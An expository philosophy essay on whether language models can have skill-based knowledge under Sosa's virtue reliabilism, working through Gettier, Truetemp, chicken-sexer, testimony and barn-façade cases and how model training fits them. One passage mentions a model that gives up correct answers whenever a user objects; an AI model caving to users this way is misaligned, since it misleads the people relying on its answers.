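# Whether language models can have skill-based knowledge

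## What skill-based knowledge is, and what a language model would need to have it

Skill-based knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's own reliable skill. The idea comes from virtue reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Ernest Sosa began to develop in 1980. On this theory, a person can know something without being able to say how the skill works, or even that it is reliable. For example, most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone but could not explain how they do it.

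Virtue reliabilism does not require knowers to explain why they are reliable. This matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer a great many questions correctly, though it is doubtful how well they can report on the way they do it. If knowledge required such an explanation, the case for saying that they know anything would be weak. It is not obvious, however, that language models meet the theory's other requirements.

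### Truth, belief and luck

Knowledge here means knowing that something is so, such as that Paris is the capital of France, rather than knowing how to swim or knowing a person. Philosophers write it as "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), epistemologists generally agreed by the 1960s that such knowledge requires at least that p is true, that S believes p, and that S is justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which all three conditions hold but the person still seems not to know.

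Keith Lehrer gave a well-known case of the same type. A colleague, Mr Nogot, gives S good reason to think that he owns a Ford, and S concludes that someone in the office owns one. Nogot is deceiving S and has no Ford. Another colleague, Mr Havit, does own one, but S doesn't know this. S's belief is true and S has good grounds for it, but those grounds have nothing to do with Havit's Ford, so S is right only by luck. Most epistemologists conclude that knowledge needs a further condition that excludes this sort of luck.

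### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) observed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as good, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly lead to true beliefs, while those they regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to false ones. His view, process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified when the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs. A justified belief can still be false, because the process need not be perfect. Goldman thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to set an exact threshold for how reliable the process must be.

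Goldman used "process" to mean a type of operation that takes certain states as inputs, such as an experience or an earlier belief, and produces beliefs as outputs. It has to be a type because only a type can have a track record, such as producing true beliefs 80% of the time. He treated reasoning and memory separately because even excellent reasoning can lead to false beliefs if it starts from false premises. He called these processes conditionally reliable if enough of their outputs are true when their inputs are true.

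The believer does not have to know any of this. In Goldman's example, a person forgot the evidence for a belief long ago and may be unable to defend it. The belief is still justified if the original evidence was good and memory has preserved the belief.

Reliabilism faces a difficulty that also affects how to interpret test scores. Every belief results from many types of process at once, and the theory needs a way to pick the one whose reliability matters. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The relevant process might be perception, vision, or the visual recognition of maple trees in sunlight, each with its own success rate. Similarly, when a model answers a chemistry question, the process could count as answering questions, answering chemistry questions, or answering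 multiple-choice chemistry questions in English, and it might be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. Reliabilists have proposed several ways of picking the right type, some based on psychology and others on how ordinary people classify such processes, but the question remains open.

### Sosa's archer

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest theory of knowledge based on Goldman's idea: S knows that p if and only if S believes p, p is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. The Nogot case shows that this theory leaves out a connection between reliability and truth. S forms a true belief by trusting a colleague's word, which is a fairly reliable process, but the reliability of the process does not explain why the belief is true.

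Sosa required that connection. He treats a belief as a kind of performance that can be assessed in the same way as an archer's shot. *Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008) distinguishes three levels of success. A shot is accurate if it hits the target. It is adroit, or skilful, if it comes from the archer's competence. It is apt if it is accurate because it is skilful. A shot can be both accurate and skilful without being apt. Suppose an expert shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second blows it back. The shot was skilful and hit the target, but it hit because of the second gust.

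A belief can go the same way: true, competently formed, and still true by luck. When a belief is true because the believer formed it competently, Sosa calls it apt, and he identifies apt belief with the basic grade of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. In one line:

A subject has animal knowledge that p if and only if it believes p, p is true, and its belief is true because of its competence.

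A competence, or in everyday terms a skill, is a stable disposition to succeed at a task in suitable conditions. Sosa holds that in the Nogot case, competence explains why S has the belief but not why the belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the natural worry of how exactly to tell these two kinds of explanation apart. Sosa later restated the condition in *Replies to My Critics* (2010), requiring that the correctness of the belief "manifest" the believer's competence. This names the relation but does not make hard cases much easier to decide.

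Several people can also share the credit for a true belief. In an interview with Marshall in *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa gives the example of a beginner at archery whose hands an expert guides. If the beginner decides only when to release the arrow, he is partly responsible for the shot being taken, but not for its accuracy. If he also influences the aim or how far the string is drawn, he earns some of the credit for the hit. A person who learns a fact from someone else's word is in a similar position. Sosa holds that a small contribution to the belief's correctness is enough, such as the care and command of language needed to understand the speaker properly.

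This matters for language models because they get most of their information from text that people wrote. On Sosa's account, a model could rely entirely on what others had discovered, but it would need to help make its answer correct, not just produce an answer.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Reflective knowledge is apt belief together with a competent grasp of one's own competence in the matter, so it requires a view of one's own reliability, which animal knowledge does not. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of Sosa's work, gives his 2007 formula for reflective knowledge as K+(p) ↔ K(K(p)), which means that S reflectively knows that p exactly when S has animal knowledge that S has animal knowledge that p.

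In Sosa's archer example, Diana, a hunter, takes a long shot in the dark while drunk and hits the animal through sheer dexterity. Her shot is apt, but it is badly chosen because she had no competent view of her chances. Sosa reserves "knowing full well" for a better performance, in which a competent estimate of the risk guides the attempt.

The chicken-sexer is philosophers' stock example of animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Chicken-sexers sort newly hatched chicks by sex with great accuracy but, as the story goes, cannot say how they tell the difference. Sosa thinks it plausible that they know the chicks' sex. He is willing to let his opponents reserve the term "rational justification" for beliefs whose grounds the believer can reach by reflection, since in his view "it is competence that matters for knowledge".

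The distinction between the two grades is controversial. Kornblith (2009), in *Sosa in perspective*, argues that it cannot serve the purpose Sosa gives it. Even *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, which defends the distinction, acknowledges that few have accepted it. This dispute matters less for language models than it may seem to, because a critic can reject the higher grade and still accept that apt belief is knowledge. The critics who would rule models out are those who think that a true belief is not knowledge at all if the believer has no idea where it came from.

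### What a complete competence includes

Sosa divides a complete competence into seat, shape and situation, as Gómez Alonso (2021) explains in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*. The seat is the innermost basis of the ability, which a good driver keeps even when asleep in bed. The shape is the present state of whoever has the ability. To be in shape to drive, the driver has to be awake and sober. The situation is the external circumstances, such as a road that is not covered in ice.

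When the situation is bad, the complete competence is missing but the seat is still there. In Sosa's example, a person with good eyes misjudges many colours in bad light, but these mistakes are not evidence that anything is wrong with their eyes. Failure in strange conditions is therefore weak evidence against a skill. But the defender of a supposed skill could then excuse every failure by calling the conditions strange. To prevent this, something other than the results has to determine the normal conditions, meaning those relative to which the skill is defined and in which it is expected to succeed.

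Sosa has suggested two things that could do so. One is social. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that the conditions in which a society values good performance help to determine which dispositions count as competence. That is why good eyesight means seeing well in decent light while sober and alert. The other is biological. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa ties the standard for everyday knowledge to humanity's evolved nature. People rely on other people's beliefs, including those of strangers they ask for directions, and they need those beliefs to be at least minimally reliable.

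The biological standard does not apply to a language model, because a model belongs to no species. The social standard might, but users want a model to work in very different conditions, and nobody has much practice yet in deciding which of those conditions count.

In 1979, Goldman discussed a related problem, in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking becomes a reliable way to form beliefs. One remedy he considered was to count only success in surroundings that nobody has arranged to fit the beliefs. Arguably, the same remedy should apply to a model that scores well on a test because the answers were in its training text.

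### Functional belief, and a stricter view

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a belief to assess. David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. But a thermometer presumably has no beliefs, so it has no knowledge either, however reliable it is.

Sosa recognises two kinds of belief. A judgmental belief involves deliberately affirming something in answer to a question, with the aim of getting it right through competence. A quiz contestant who guesses wildly also tries to say something true, but does not judge in this sense. A functional belief is a state that represents something as so and guides behaviour without any conscious act of judging, such as a person's belief about where the furniture is as they cross a familiar room. Functional beliefs also aim at accuracy, but this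 aim comes from their function rather than anyone's intention. Sosa says explicitly that his account covers such aims.

Functional belief is the more promising candidate for a language model because it does not require consciousness. It is still demanding, since the model must have a state that has a definite content, guides what the model does, and has the function of being accurate. Evolution plausibly gives human perception this function. It is much less clear whether training gives a model's internal states the function of representing the world or only that of predicting text.

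Linda Zagzebski's version of virtue epistemology is more demanding. For her, an intellectual virtue is an acquired excellence of character, such as open-mindedness or intellectual courage, rather than a faculty like good eyesight. Each intellectual virtue requires a characteristic motive, which is ultimately a desire for truth, and reliable success in achieving what that motive aims at. Knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue. On her view, a system with no desire for truth would have no knowledge, however accurate it was, so anyone crediting a language model with knowledge would first have to show that it has motives.

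The main objection is that people acquire a good deal of knowledge too easily for it to require a truth-seeking motive. Someone who hears a loud bang knows there was a noise, whether or not they care about truth. Sosa raises the problem of easily acquired knowledge against Zagzebski, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with him but doubts some details of his argument. If Sosa is right, the lack of a truth-seeking motive would not by itself show that models know nothing, but it could still rule out the more demanding intellectual achievements that Zagzebski has in mind.

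### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and an algorithm then changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This reduces the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for truth, and a common falsehood can be as easy to predict as a common truth. But a network that has learned a lot of geography will predict texts about geography better than one that has not. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers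 and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. Some scores depend on whether the answer is right, and others only on whether a rater likes it.

A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers a question. Software turns the question into tokens and each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation transforms the result. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Many current models write out lengthy working before they answer, and many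 can search the web or run a program and use the results.

Sosa's three parts fit this picture fairly well. The weights are the natural candidate for the seat, since they persist from one conversation to the next. The shape might include the settings for a particular run, such as how randomly the model picks tokens. The situation would include the wording of the question, any documents that come with it, and whether the world has changed since the developers collected its training text. Web search is harder to place, because it could be part of the model's competence or an outside source on which the model relies, as a driver relies on a road sign.

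### Five questions for the evidence

Given the definition of animal knowledge and the way these systems work, the evidence has to answer five questions.

1. Is there a belief? A functional belief would be enough, but a correct sentence on a screen does not establish one. Some philosophers ask for less than others here: on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, for example, what counts is whether treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour.
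2. Is it reliably true? This calls for measurements of accuracy, and for some defensible choice of which questions to group together when measuring it.
3. Is its truth due to the model's own skill? A correct answer could also come from chance, from a hint in the wording of the question, or from a test item that the model has simply memorised. And if the credit belongs entirely to the people who wrote the training text, the model is like the beginner who only lets go of the arrow.
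4. Does lack of self-knowledge matter? For animal knowledge, Sosa's answer is no. Many philosophers have the opposite reaction to Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, who has accurate beliefs about the temperature from a device in his head that he knows nothing about.
5. Which conditions are normal? A model may do well on questions in a familiar form and badly after a small change of wording. Whether the change exposes a lack of skill, or only takes the skill outside its proper conditions, depends on where the boundary lies. A person who sees the one real barn in a district full of barn façades raises a similar problem, since the person's eyesight works perfectly and could easily have led to a mistake there.

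## Thought experiments on skill, luck and surroundings

Philosophers test definitions of knowledge on invented cases. If a character meets the definition but seems not to know, or seems to know without meeting it, either the definition or the reaction to the story is wrong. The cases that have troubled virtue reliabilism most involve three kinds of people, each of whom a language model resembles only in part: people who have no idea that they are reliable, people who owe the truth of their belief to someone else, and people who could easily have been wrong in the place where they happened to be.

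### Norman and Truetemp

In a thought experiment Laurence BonJour published in 1980, a man named Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour argues that Norman doesn't know this. As far as Norman can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, so he should treat the belief as a hunch and give it up.

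In *Knowledge and Reliability*, Nagel (2012) discusses Norman together with Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has put a tiny device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. He knows nothing about the device. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer says that when Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he surely does not know it, because he has no idea why the thought came to him or that such thoughts are almost always correct. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* points out that Truetemp is harder to dismiss than Norman, because his story does not so obviously rely on a scientifically disreputable power.

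A language model that names the capital of Australia without writing out any working is in a position rather like Norman's. Nothing accompanying the answer indicates whether it came from an encyclopaedia, a novel or a coincidence of wording. But Norman otherwise relies on sight, hearing and memory, so his clairvoyance is unusual enough to give him some reason to distrust it, whereas a model ordinarily answers from its weights. Norman also has no evidence about his power, while current models' training text contains a good deal about language models, including the sorts of mistakes they make.

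Truetemp already had a working mind before his operation, and the surgeon added a device that bypasses his judgment, whereas training produces everything a language model has, including whatever it uses to check an answer. A closer parallel to Truetemp would be a finished model in which an engineer had altered a few weights so that it gave one new correct answer, without changing its other answers.

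### What reliabilists reply

Goldman agrees that people like Norman and Truetemp seem not to know, but denies that this refutes reliabilism. In his view, people keep something like a mental list of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, sorted by how reliable they have seemed in the past, and judge a new case by which of these it resembles. Norman's clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which is on most people's bad list, so they judge that he does not know even after hearing that he is reliable. Nagel objects that this explanation works less well for Truetemp, whose thinking resembles neither a bad method nor a good one, so one might expect people to have no clear reaction rather than a negative one.

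Goldman's explanation concerns people's judgments, which may not match the facts about who is reliable. If it applies to language models, someone who thinks of a model as a kind of search engine will probably credit it with knowledge more readily than someone who has mainly heard about chatbots inventing references. Neither reaction would be strong evidence about whether the model knows anything.

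Nagel defends reliabilism differently, using psychologists' distinction between two kinds of thinking. Recognising a face is fast and automatic, and people cannot observe how they do it. Long division is slow and controlled, and its reliability depends on what the person holds in mind at each step. Nagel notices that in the stories about Truetemp and about Amanda, a later clairvoyant of BonJour's, a thought first arrives and the character then accepts it. People normally use slow thinking to decide whether to accept an odd thought, but these characters have nothing in mind to check it against. Truetemp would apparently have accepted the thoughts just as readily if the device had read too hot or too cold. On this reading, the process that leads to his belief is unreliable as a whole, so the case is not a counterexample to reliabilism.

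A critic can repair the story by adding a failsafe that stops Truetemp accepting the thoughts if the device becomes inaccurate. Nagel answers that people have no intuitive grasp of acceptance that depends on accuracy but not on anything the person is aware of, so their reactions to the repaired story are unreliable. She thinks the same of reactions to a version with no stage of acceptance, because the story has already made readers self-conscious, which leads them to judge automatic thinking unfairly. This second part of her defence is less satisfying, since it explains away a reaction that many people still have.

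Nagel's two stages have a rough counterpart in models that write out their working. A model may produce a first answer reliably and then review it badly. If it endorses every first answer, right or wrong, it is doing what Truetemp does. The review adds something if the model drops its wrong answers more often than its right ones. A model that answers without review is more like a person recognising a face, and she sees nothing wrong with being reliable in that way.

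John Greco, another leading virtue reliabilist, locates Truetemp's problem in the device, saying in a remark Nagel cites that "Truetemp accepts the truth because the tempucomp is reliable, not because he is reliable". For Greco, a reliable disposition produces knowledge only if it belongs to the believer's cognitive character. It has to be stable and also integrated, which means it works with the believer's other ways of forming beliefs and responds to evidence against the beliefs it produces. If Truetemp were shivering in the snow and still accepted that it was 104 degrees, the device would clearly not be integrated.

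Integration can happen without reflection. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, imagine a thirsty gazelle that looks around a waterhole, sees no predators and believes that it is safe to drink. When it hears a rustle in the bushes, it changes its belief and runs. It only has to be sensitive to the evidence, without thinking of it as evidence. It is harder to respond to undermining evidence, which casts doubt on the source of a belief rather than directly on the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who sees a vase that looks red and then hears from a friend that the vase is white and a red light is shining on it. Melis and Monsó argue that some animals can respond to such evidence too.

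Researchers can therefore test a language model against Greco's demand by checking whether its answers on related matters fit together, and whether it relies less on a document after being told that the document is a forgery. A model probably has some advantage over Truetemp, because the same network handles every topic and each answer can draw on everything earlier in the conversation. But this does not guarantee that its answers fit together, and a model that gives up a correct answer whenever a user objects is not responding to evidence.

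Jack Lyons gives another reason why Norman's belief is not justified. He holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from what he calls a primal system. Such a system is hidden from introspection and develops through both learning and innate constraints, as human vision does. Readers tend to assume that Norman acquired his power recently, perhaps from radioactive waste, in which case it is not a primal system. A language model arguably comes closer to meeting Lyons's conditions, because its workings are largely hidden from it and it learned under constraints that its designers fixed in advance. It is unclear whether a designed architecture can substitute for innate constraints, since Lyons drew his idea from the study of minds that developed naturally.

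Juan Comesaña requires evidence as well as reliability, and Norman has no evidence about where the President is. A model that answers from a document it has been given has something like evidence. It is harder to say what evidence it has when it answers from its weights, but the same is true of Goldman's believer who has forgotten the original evidence.

*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects the reliabilist replies it considers and proposes that Norman and Truetemp have a reason to doubt their own beliefs, which cancels the justification that reliability would otherwise provide. It explains this reason in terms of proper function. Roughly, a human mind that is working properly would be suspicious of a belief that came from nowhere. If so, the verdict on Norman may not apply to other kinds of system, because what a system should be suspicious of depends on its proper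 function.

### The chicken sexer

The philosophers' version of the chicken sexer, whom Sosa is inclined to credit with knowledge, leaves out much about the real profession. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that poultry owners once had to wait five or six weeks for adult feathers to appear before they could separate males from females. No one found a visible difference in day-old chicks until the 1920s. A Japanese school began to run two-year courses. Training includes rare and confusing examples and explicit instruction in which features to look at. An expert can sort 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour with close to 100% accuracy, and often reports simply seeing that a chick is male or female.

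Horsey argues that this is not unusual, since people also cannot explain how they recognise a chair or a tiger. He also thinks that experts rely on separate features even when they seem to take in the whole at a glance. He cites evidence from reading, where most people think they recognise whole words. When experimenters asked whether a word named a flower and then showed "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often mistakenly said yes. They had evidently turned the letters into sounds without noticing. So people may have an orderly skill even if they cannot describe it or describe it wrongly.

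Real chicken sexers do not know how they succeed but, unlike Norman, they presumably know that they succeed, because they have had long training and farmers keep paying them. A chicken sexer who had never found out whether any of the chicks grew into hens would be a much better test of Sosa's view, and it is not obvious that people would still say this person knew the chicks' sex.

Like a chicken sexer, a language model gets a great deal of feedback in training and may be unable to explain the ability that results. But the feedback changes the model's weights without leaving it a memory of having been right. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model has a usable sense of its own reliability, and how much practical value such a sense would have.

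Chicken sexers also understand what they are saying, but a model may not. Robert Brandom has discussed a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but Brandom is reluctant to say that it knows anything, because he thinks it lacks the concept of red and so cannot believe that the thing is red. A model's high accuracy would not be enough to show whether it is more like the chicken sexer or the parrot.

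### The traveller in Chicago

In Jennifer Lackey's best-known case, which Priest retells, Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to go to the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult passer-by he sees, who knows the city very well and gives him perfect directions, and he believes her without hesitation. Lackey holds that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that his belief is true mainly because of the passer-by's knowledge of Chicago, not any skill of his. If Lackey is right on both points, a person can know something without deserving credit for being right about it, and virtue reliabilism is false.

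More generally, she argues that no standard of credit can do everything the theory needs. The standard has to be high enough to exclude people who are right by luck, like the man who trusts Mr Nogot about the Ford, but low enough to include Morris. Both men did much the same thing when they believed what somebody told them.

Wayne Riggs replies that Morris does not know where the tower is, because picking a stranger at random and accepting whatever they say is a terrible way to form beliefs. This saves the theory, but it also implies that people lack much of the knowledge they seem to have, since they learn many things in roughly this way. Greco replies that Morris does deserve credit. He compares Morris to a footballer who scores an easy goal from a brilliant pass. The player who made the pass did the harder part, but the scorer still deserves credit.

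Sosa would treat Morris like the beginner at archery whose hands an expert guides. Morris earns a share of the credit because the competence belongs to several people together. Freschi (2013) reports that Lackey rejects this along with the other attempts to adjust the notion of credit. The difficulty is that Nogot's victim also contributed his understanding of the language and his ordinary caution, so Sosa needs to explain why the same contribution helps to make Morris's belief true but not the belief about the Ford. A reasonable answer is that Morris's informant passed on something she knew, so an unbroken line of competence connected the tower to his belief, whereas Nogot's lie broke the line.

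Credit is different from praise. Priest notes that to credit someone with a true belief is to attribute its truth to them, which need not mean that they did anything admirable. So although it seems odd to praise a language model, that alone does not show that it earns no credit.

A model depends on other people even more than Morris does for much of what it gets right about the world. If a model reproduces a sentence that appeared many times in its training text, the writers' knowledge explains why the sentence is true, and we can say at most for the model what Greco says for Morris. Some philosophers would go further and say that a model is only a tool for passing on what the writers knew.

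Even Morris does a little sorting, though, since he asks an adult and would presumably notice if she directed him into the middle of Lake Michigan. A model would do the same by favouring good sources over bad ones. The web contains plenty of false statements about any popular topic, and a model that always repeated the most common version would be right only when most writers were. A model would contribute something of its own if it regularly gave the correct answer where the common answer was wrong, combined facts from separate texts into an answer found in none of them, or solved a problem nobody had solved before. The writers would then deserve some of the credit for its success, but not all of it, as teachers do for a pupil's.

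The developers also have a claim to credit, because they chose the text and the training method. But producing a skill is different from exercising it. Even if a coach is responsible for how well an archer shoots, the hit is still due to the archer's competence. The surgeon who operated on Truetemp could also be described as a sort of coach, which is one reason Greco needs the further requirement of integration.

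When a model searches the web, part of the work happens outside it. Seneca wrote of a rich Roman with a bad memory, Calvisius Sabinus, who bought slaves to memorize Homer and other poets and believed that he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler discusses how such cases bear on credit in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*. Epistemologists who tie knowledge to credit usually assume that the abilities involved are inside the knower's head, which is doubtful if thinking can take place partly outside it. Pritchard (2010) argues in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis* that the idea of a cognitive ability is compatible with this possibility. If he is right, a search tool might count as part of a model's competence, at least if the model used it consistently and detected bad results.

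### Barn façades

Goldman published the barn case in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through a district with many façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and believes it is a barn. There is nothing wrong with his eyes or the light, but he would have been mistaken if he had looked at almost any other barn-like thing nearby.

Goldman denies that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. Pritchard agrees, because he thinks that knowledge has to be safe, which means roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Sosa disagrees. He thinks Henry's belief is apt, meaning that it is true because of Henry's ability to recognise barns, and that Henry therefore has animal knowledge. Sosa used to deny that Henry also had reflective knowledge. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he changed his mind in 2021, when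 he developed a theory of what people can take for granted without being negligent. On this theory, an ordinary driver can assume that a district is not full of fake barns.

Sosa also argues against requiring safety. People dream every night, so someone who is awake and sees a fire could perhaps easily have been dreaming of one. If that possibility is close enough to make the waking belief unsafe, then a theory that requires safety implies that people know very little through their senses. Sosa requires only that the belief be true in similar situations where the person uses the same skill, in a similar condition and similar circumstances. A dreamer is not in a similar condition to someone who is awake, so the possibility of dreaming doesn't stop the waking belief from meeting this weaker requirement.

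Henry's luck is environmental, meaning that his skill worked but could easily have led him into error in those surroundings. In the Nogot case, as with Sosa's arrow and the two gusts of wind, luck comes between the skill and the success. Pritchard describes an archer who picks a target at random and hits it. Unknown to him, invisible force fields protect all the other targets. He was lucky in his choice, but nothing interfered with the shot, so the hit was his own achievement. Henry is like this archer. Pritchard accepts that Henry's success is an achievement and concludes that an achievement of this kind is not always knowledge, whereas Sosa concludes that it is.

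Suppose a user gives a language model the names of twenty court cases, nineteen of them invented, and asks for a summary of one. By luck, the user picks the real case, and the model summarises it correctly, but it would have summarised any of the others just as confidently. If the model's ability to recall cases explains why the summary is right, Sosa's reasoning suggests that the model has animal knowledge, if it has beliefs at all, while Pritchard's suggests that it does not. However, lawyers expect one another to notice when a case does not exist, so a tendency to summarise invented cases might be a defect in the model's skill, and not just bad luck in its surroundings.

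Henry's case has the same ambiguity. He is in an excellent position to recognise barns if his circumstances are the road, the daylight and the barn in front of him, but in a bad one if they are the whole district. *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) makes this point about people who learn things from others. Sosa's framework does not specify what to count as the circumstances, yet the choice can determine whether a belief is apt. The paper concludes that applying the theory requires a prior sense of who knows what. That sense is at least fairly well practised for people, but relying on it for language models would come close to assuming the answer.

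### Temp and the hidden helper

In Pritchard's thought experiment, Temp checks the temperature of a room by looking at a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, and its reading varies randomly within a certain range. A helper hidden in the room controls the heating. Whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper makes the temperature match the reading, so Temp is always right.

Temp's beliefs are reliable and safe, because the helper adjusts the temperature to match them, so they could not easily be false. Yet he does not seem to know the temperature, because his beliefs do not respond to it as they should. Their reliability comes from the helper rather than from any skill of Temp's. Henry's case, which involves environmental luck, is different because he has a real skill and is lucky that it does not mislead him. Temp has no relevant skill, and he needs no luck as long as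 the helper keeps adjusting the temperature.

The case counts against any theory on which reliability and truth are enough for knowledge. It is no problem for Sosa, since Temp's competence does not explain why his belief is true. Pritchard also concludes that knowledge has two separate requirements, ability and safety, since Henry meets only the first and Temp only the second.

A language model can also have something like the helper. If a program produced answers almost at random, and a separate checker deleted the wrong ones before anyone saw them, users would find the answers highly reliable, but the program would deserve no credit for that. The credit would belong to the checker, or perhaps to the program and the checker together. Unlike the helper in Temp, the checker selects answers instead of changing the facts. A closer match to Temp would be a model whose statements made themselves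 true. For instance, it might call an unknown restaurant the most popular in town, and so many people might believe it that the restaurant became the most popular.

A high score on a test therefore doesn't show where the reliability comes from. The natural check is to remove the helper and see how much reliability remains. Temp would immediately start making mistakes if he moved to another room, whereas Henry would do better almost anywhere else. But this comparison only works if we can decide which surroundings should count.

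### Which surroundings are normal

Horsey describes a group of bird-watchers who could not identify a wading bird in the distance. When it came closer, it turned out to belong to a very common species but to have lost its tail. It would be harsh to conclude that the bird-watchers could not recognise common birds, since their skill was for birds with tails. But that excuse needs an independent reason to treat birds with tails as the normal case. Philosophers have looked for that reason in the history of the skill, in the place where the skilled person lives and in the interests of those who rely on the skill.

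Ruth Millikan defines a trait's function as whatever earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it survived. Normal conditions are those in which they managed to do it, and these can be rare. Very few sperm reach an egg, for example, but the function of a sperm's tail is still to get it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter Graham has used this idea of function in a theory of when people are entitled to their beliefs.

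On Millikan's approach, the normal conditions for a language model are those in which training shaped its weights. For the first stage of training, the normal condition is text like the training text, and the function is prediction, which does not require truth. Later training gives more support to the claim that the model has the function of being accurate. If a model was trained on mathematics problems with an automatic check that rewarded only correct answers, its present weights exist partly because they produced correct answers. The claim is therefore better supported for mathematics than for, say, essays that human raters scored by how much they liked them.

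Alvin Plantinga holds that a belief can be knowledge only if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the kind of environment they were designed for, according to a design plan that aims at truth and is likely to achieve it. The designer might be God or, in a looser sense, evolution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such "proper function" theories as a version of reliabilism. Language models are unusual in having human designers who publish descriptions of what their products are for, so normal conditions could be the intended uses. But developers also want models to be pleasant, cautious and profitable, and only some of a model's features are designed to aim at truth. Developers would also have an interest in describing the intended uses narrowly whenever a model failed.

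Theories that rely on history or design face a standard objection. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no history and no designer, so on these theories its eyes have no function and it knows nothing, although it can do everything the original can. Sosa used this example against Plantinga. The objection matters less in practice for language models, since any copy of a model inherits the history of the original.

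Hilary Kornblith regards knowledge as a natural phenomenon found in many species. On his account, an animal's ways of forming beliefs have to be reliable in the environment where it lives, because knowledge explains how the animal copes with its surroundings and satisfies its needs. The closest thing a language model has to a habitat is its everyday use, including the misspelt, vague and leading questions people ask. On this view, a sample of real conversations would be a better test than an examination. The drawback is that a model's surroundings can change completely within months, when a company puts it into a new product, and the model has no needs of its own to determine which part of those surroundings matters most.

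Sosa appeals to the interests of those who rely on a skill, and Jarrett Leplin takes a similar approach. According to Christensen (2007), Leplin calls a method reliable if it never produces false beliefs in normal conditions, meaning conditions that are typical when people use the method and that its users naturally take for granted. Christensen worries that this is too strict, and gives the example of trusting the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Even a very good encyclopaedia contains some mistakes, so trusting it can produce false beliefs in normal conditions. The same is true of a good language model. Sosa, by contrast, requires only that a competence succeed reliably enough.

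With language models, the typical conditions can also differ from those that users take for granted. Many people who ask about a recent event assume that the model has up-to-date information, but it may have none later than its training text. If users' interests set the standard, the model fails these people in conditions they have good reason to regard as normal. Different users also have different interests. A hospital needs a model to cope with hurried, abbreviated notes, while a mathematician may not mind having to state a problem carefully. The same model could then have a competence by one group's standard but not by another's. It may seem odd for knowledge to depend on users' interests, but a defender of Sosa can reply that interests only determine which ability is in question, and that whether the model has it is a matter of fact.

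The table gives a rough idea of what each approach would count as normal. It assumes a general-purpose chatbot without web access.

| What the user asks | History (Millikan) | Design (Plantinga) | Habitat (Kornblith) | Interests (Sosa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common factual question in unusual but clear words | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| A question about last week's news | Not normal | Not normal, unless the developer offers the model for this | Normal if people often ask such questions | Normal for those who rely on it for news |
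| A question with a false assumption in it, such as an invented court case | Normal only if training included such questions | Normal if the developer meant the model to correct mistakes | Normal, since people often make mistakes | Normal for almost everyone |
| A string of nonsense chosen to make the model fail | Normal only if training included such attacks | Normal only where the developer promised resistance to attack | Not normal, unless attacks are common | Not normal for most users, but normal for those worried about security |

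The four approaches disagree most about news and invented cases, so anyone who uses a model's failures on these to show that it lacks a skill needs to defend a choice of approach. But all four count clear rewordings of common questions as normal conditions. If a model answers such a question correctly in one form and wrongly in another, its defenders cannot blame the conditions, as they could for the bird-watchers.

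## Arguments over whether language models are knowers or tools

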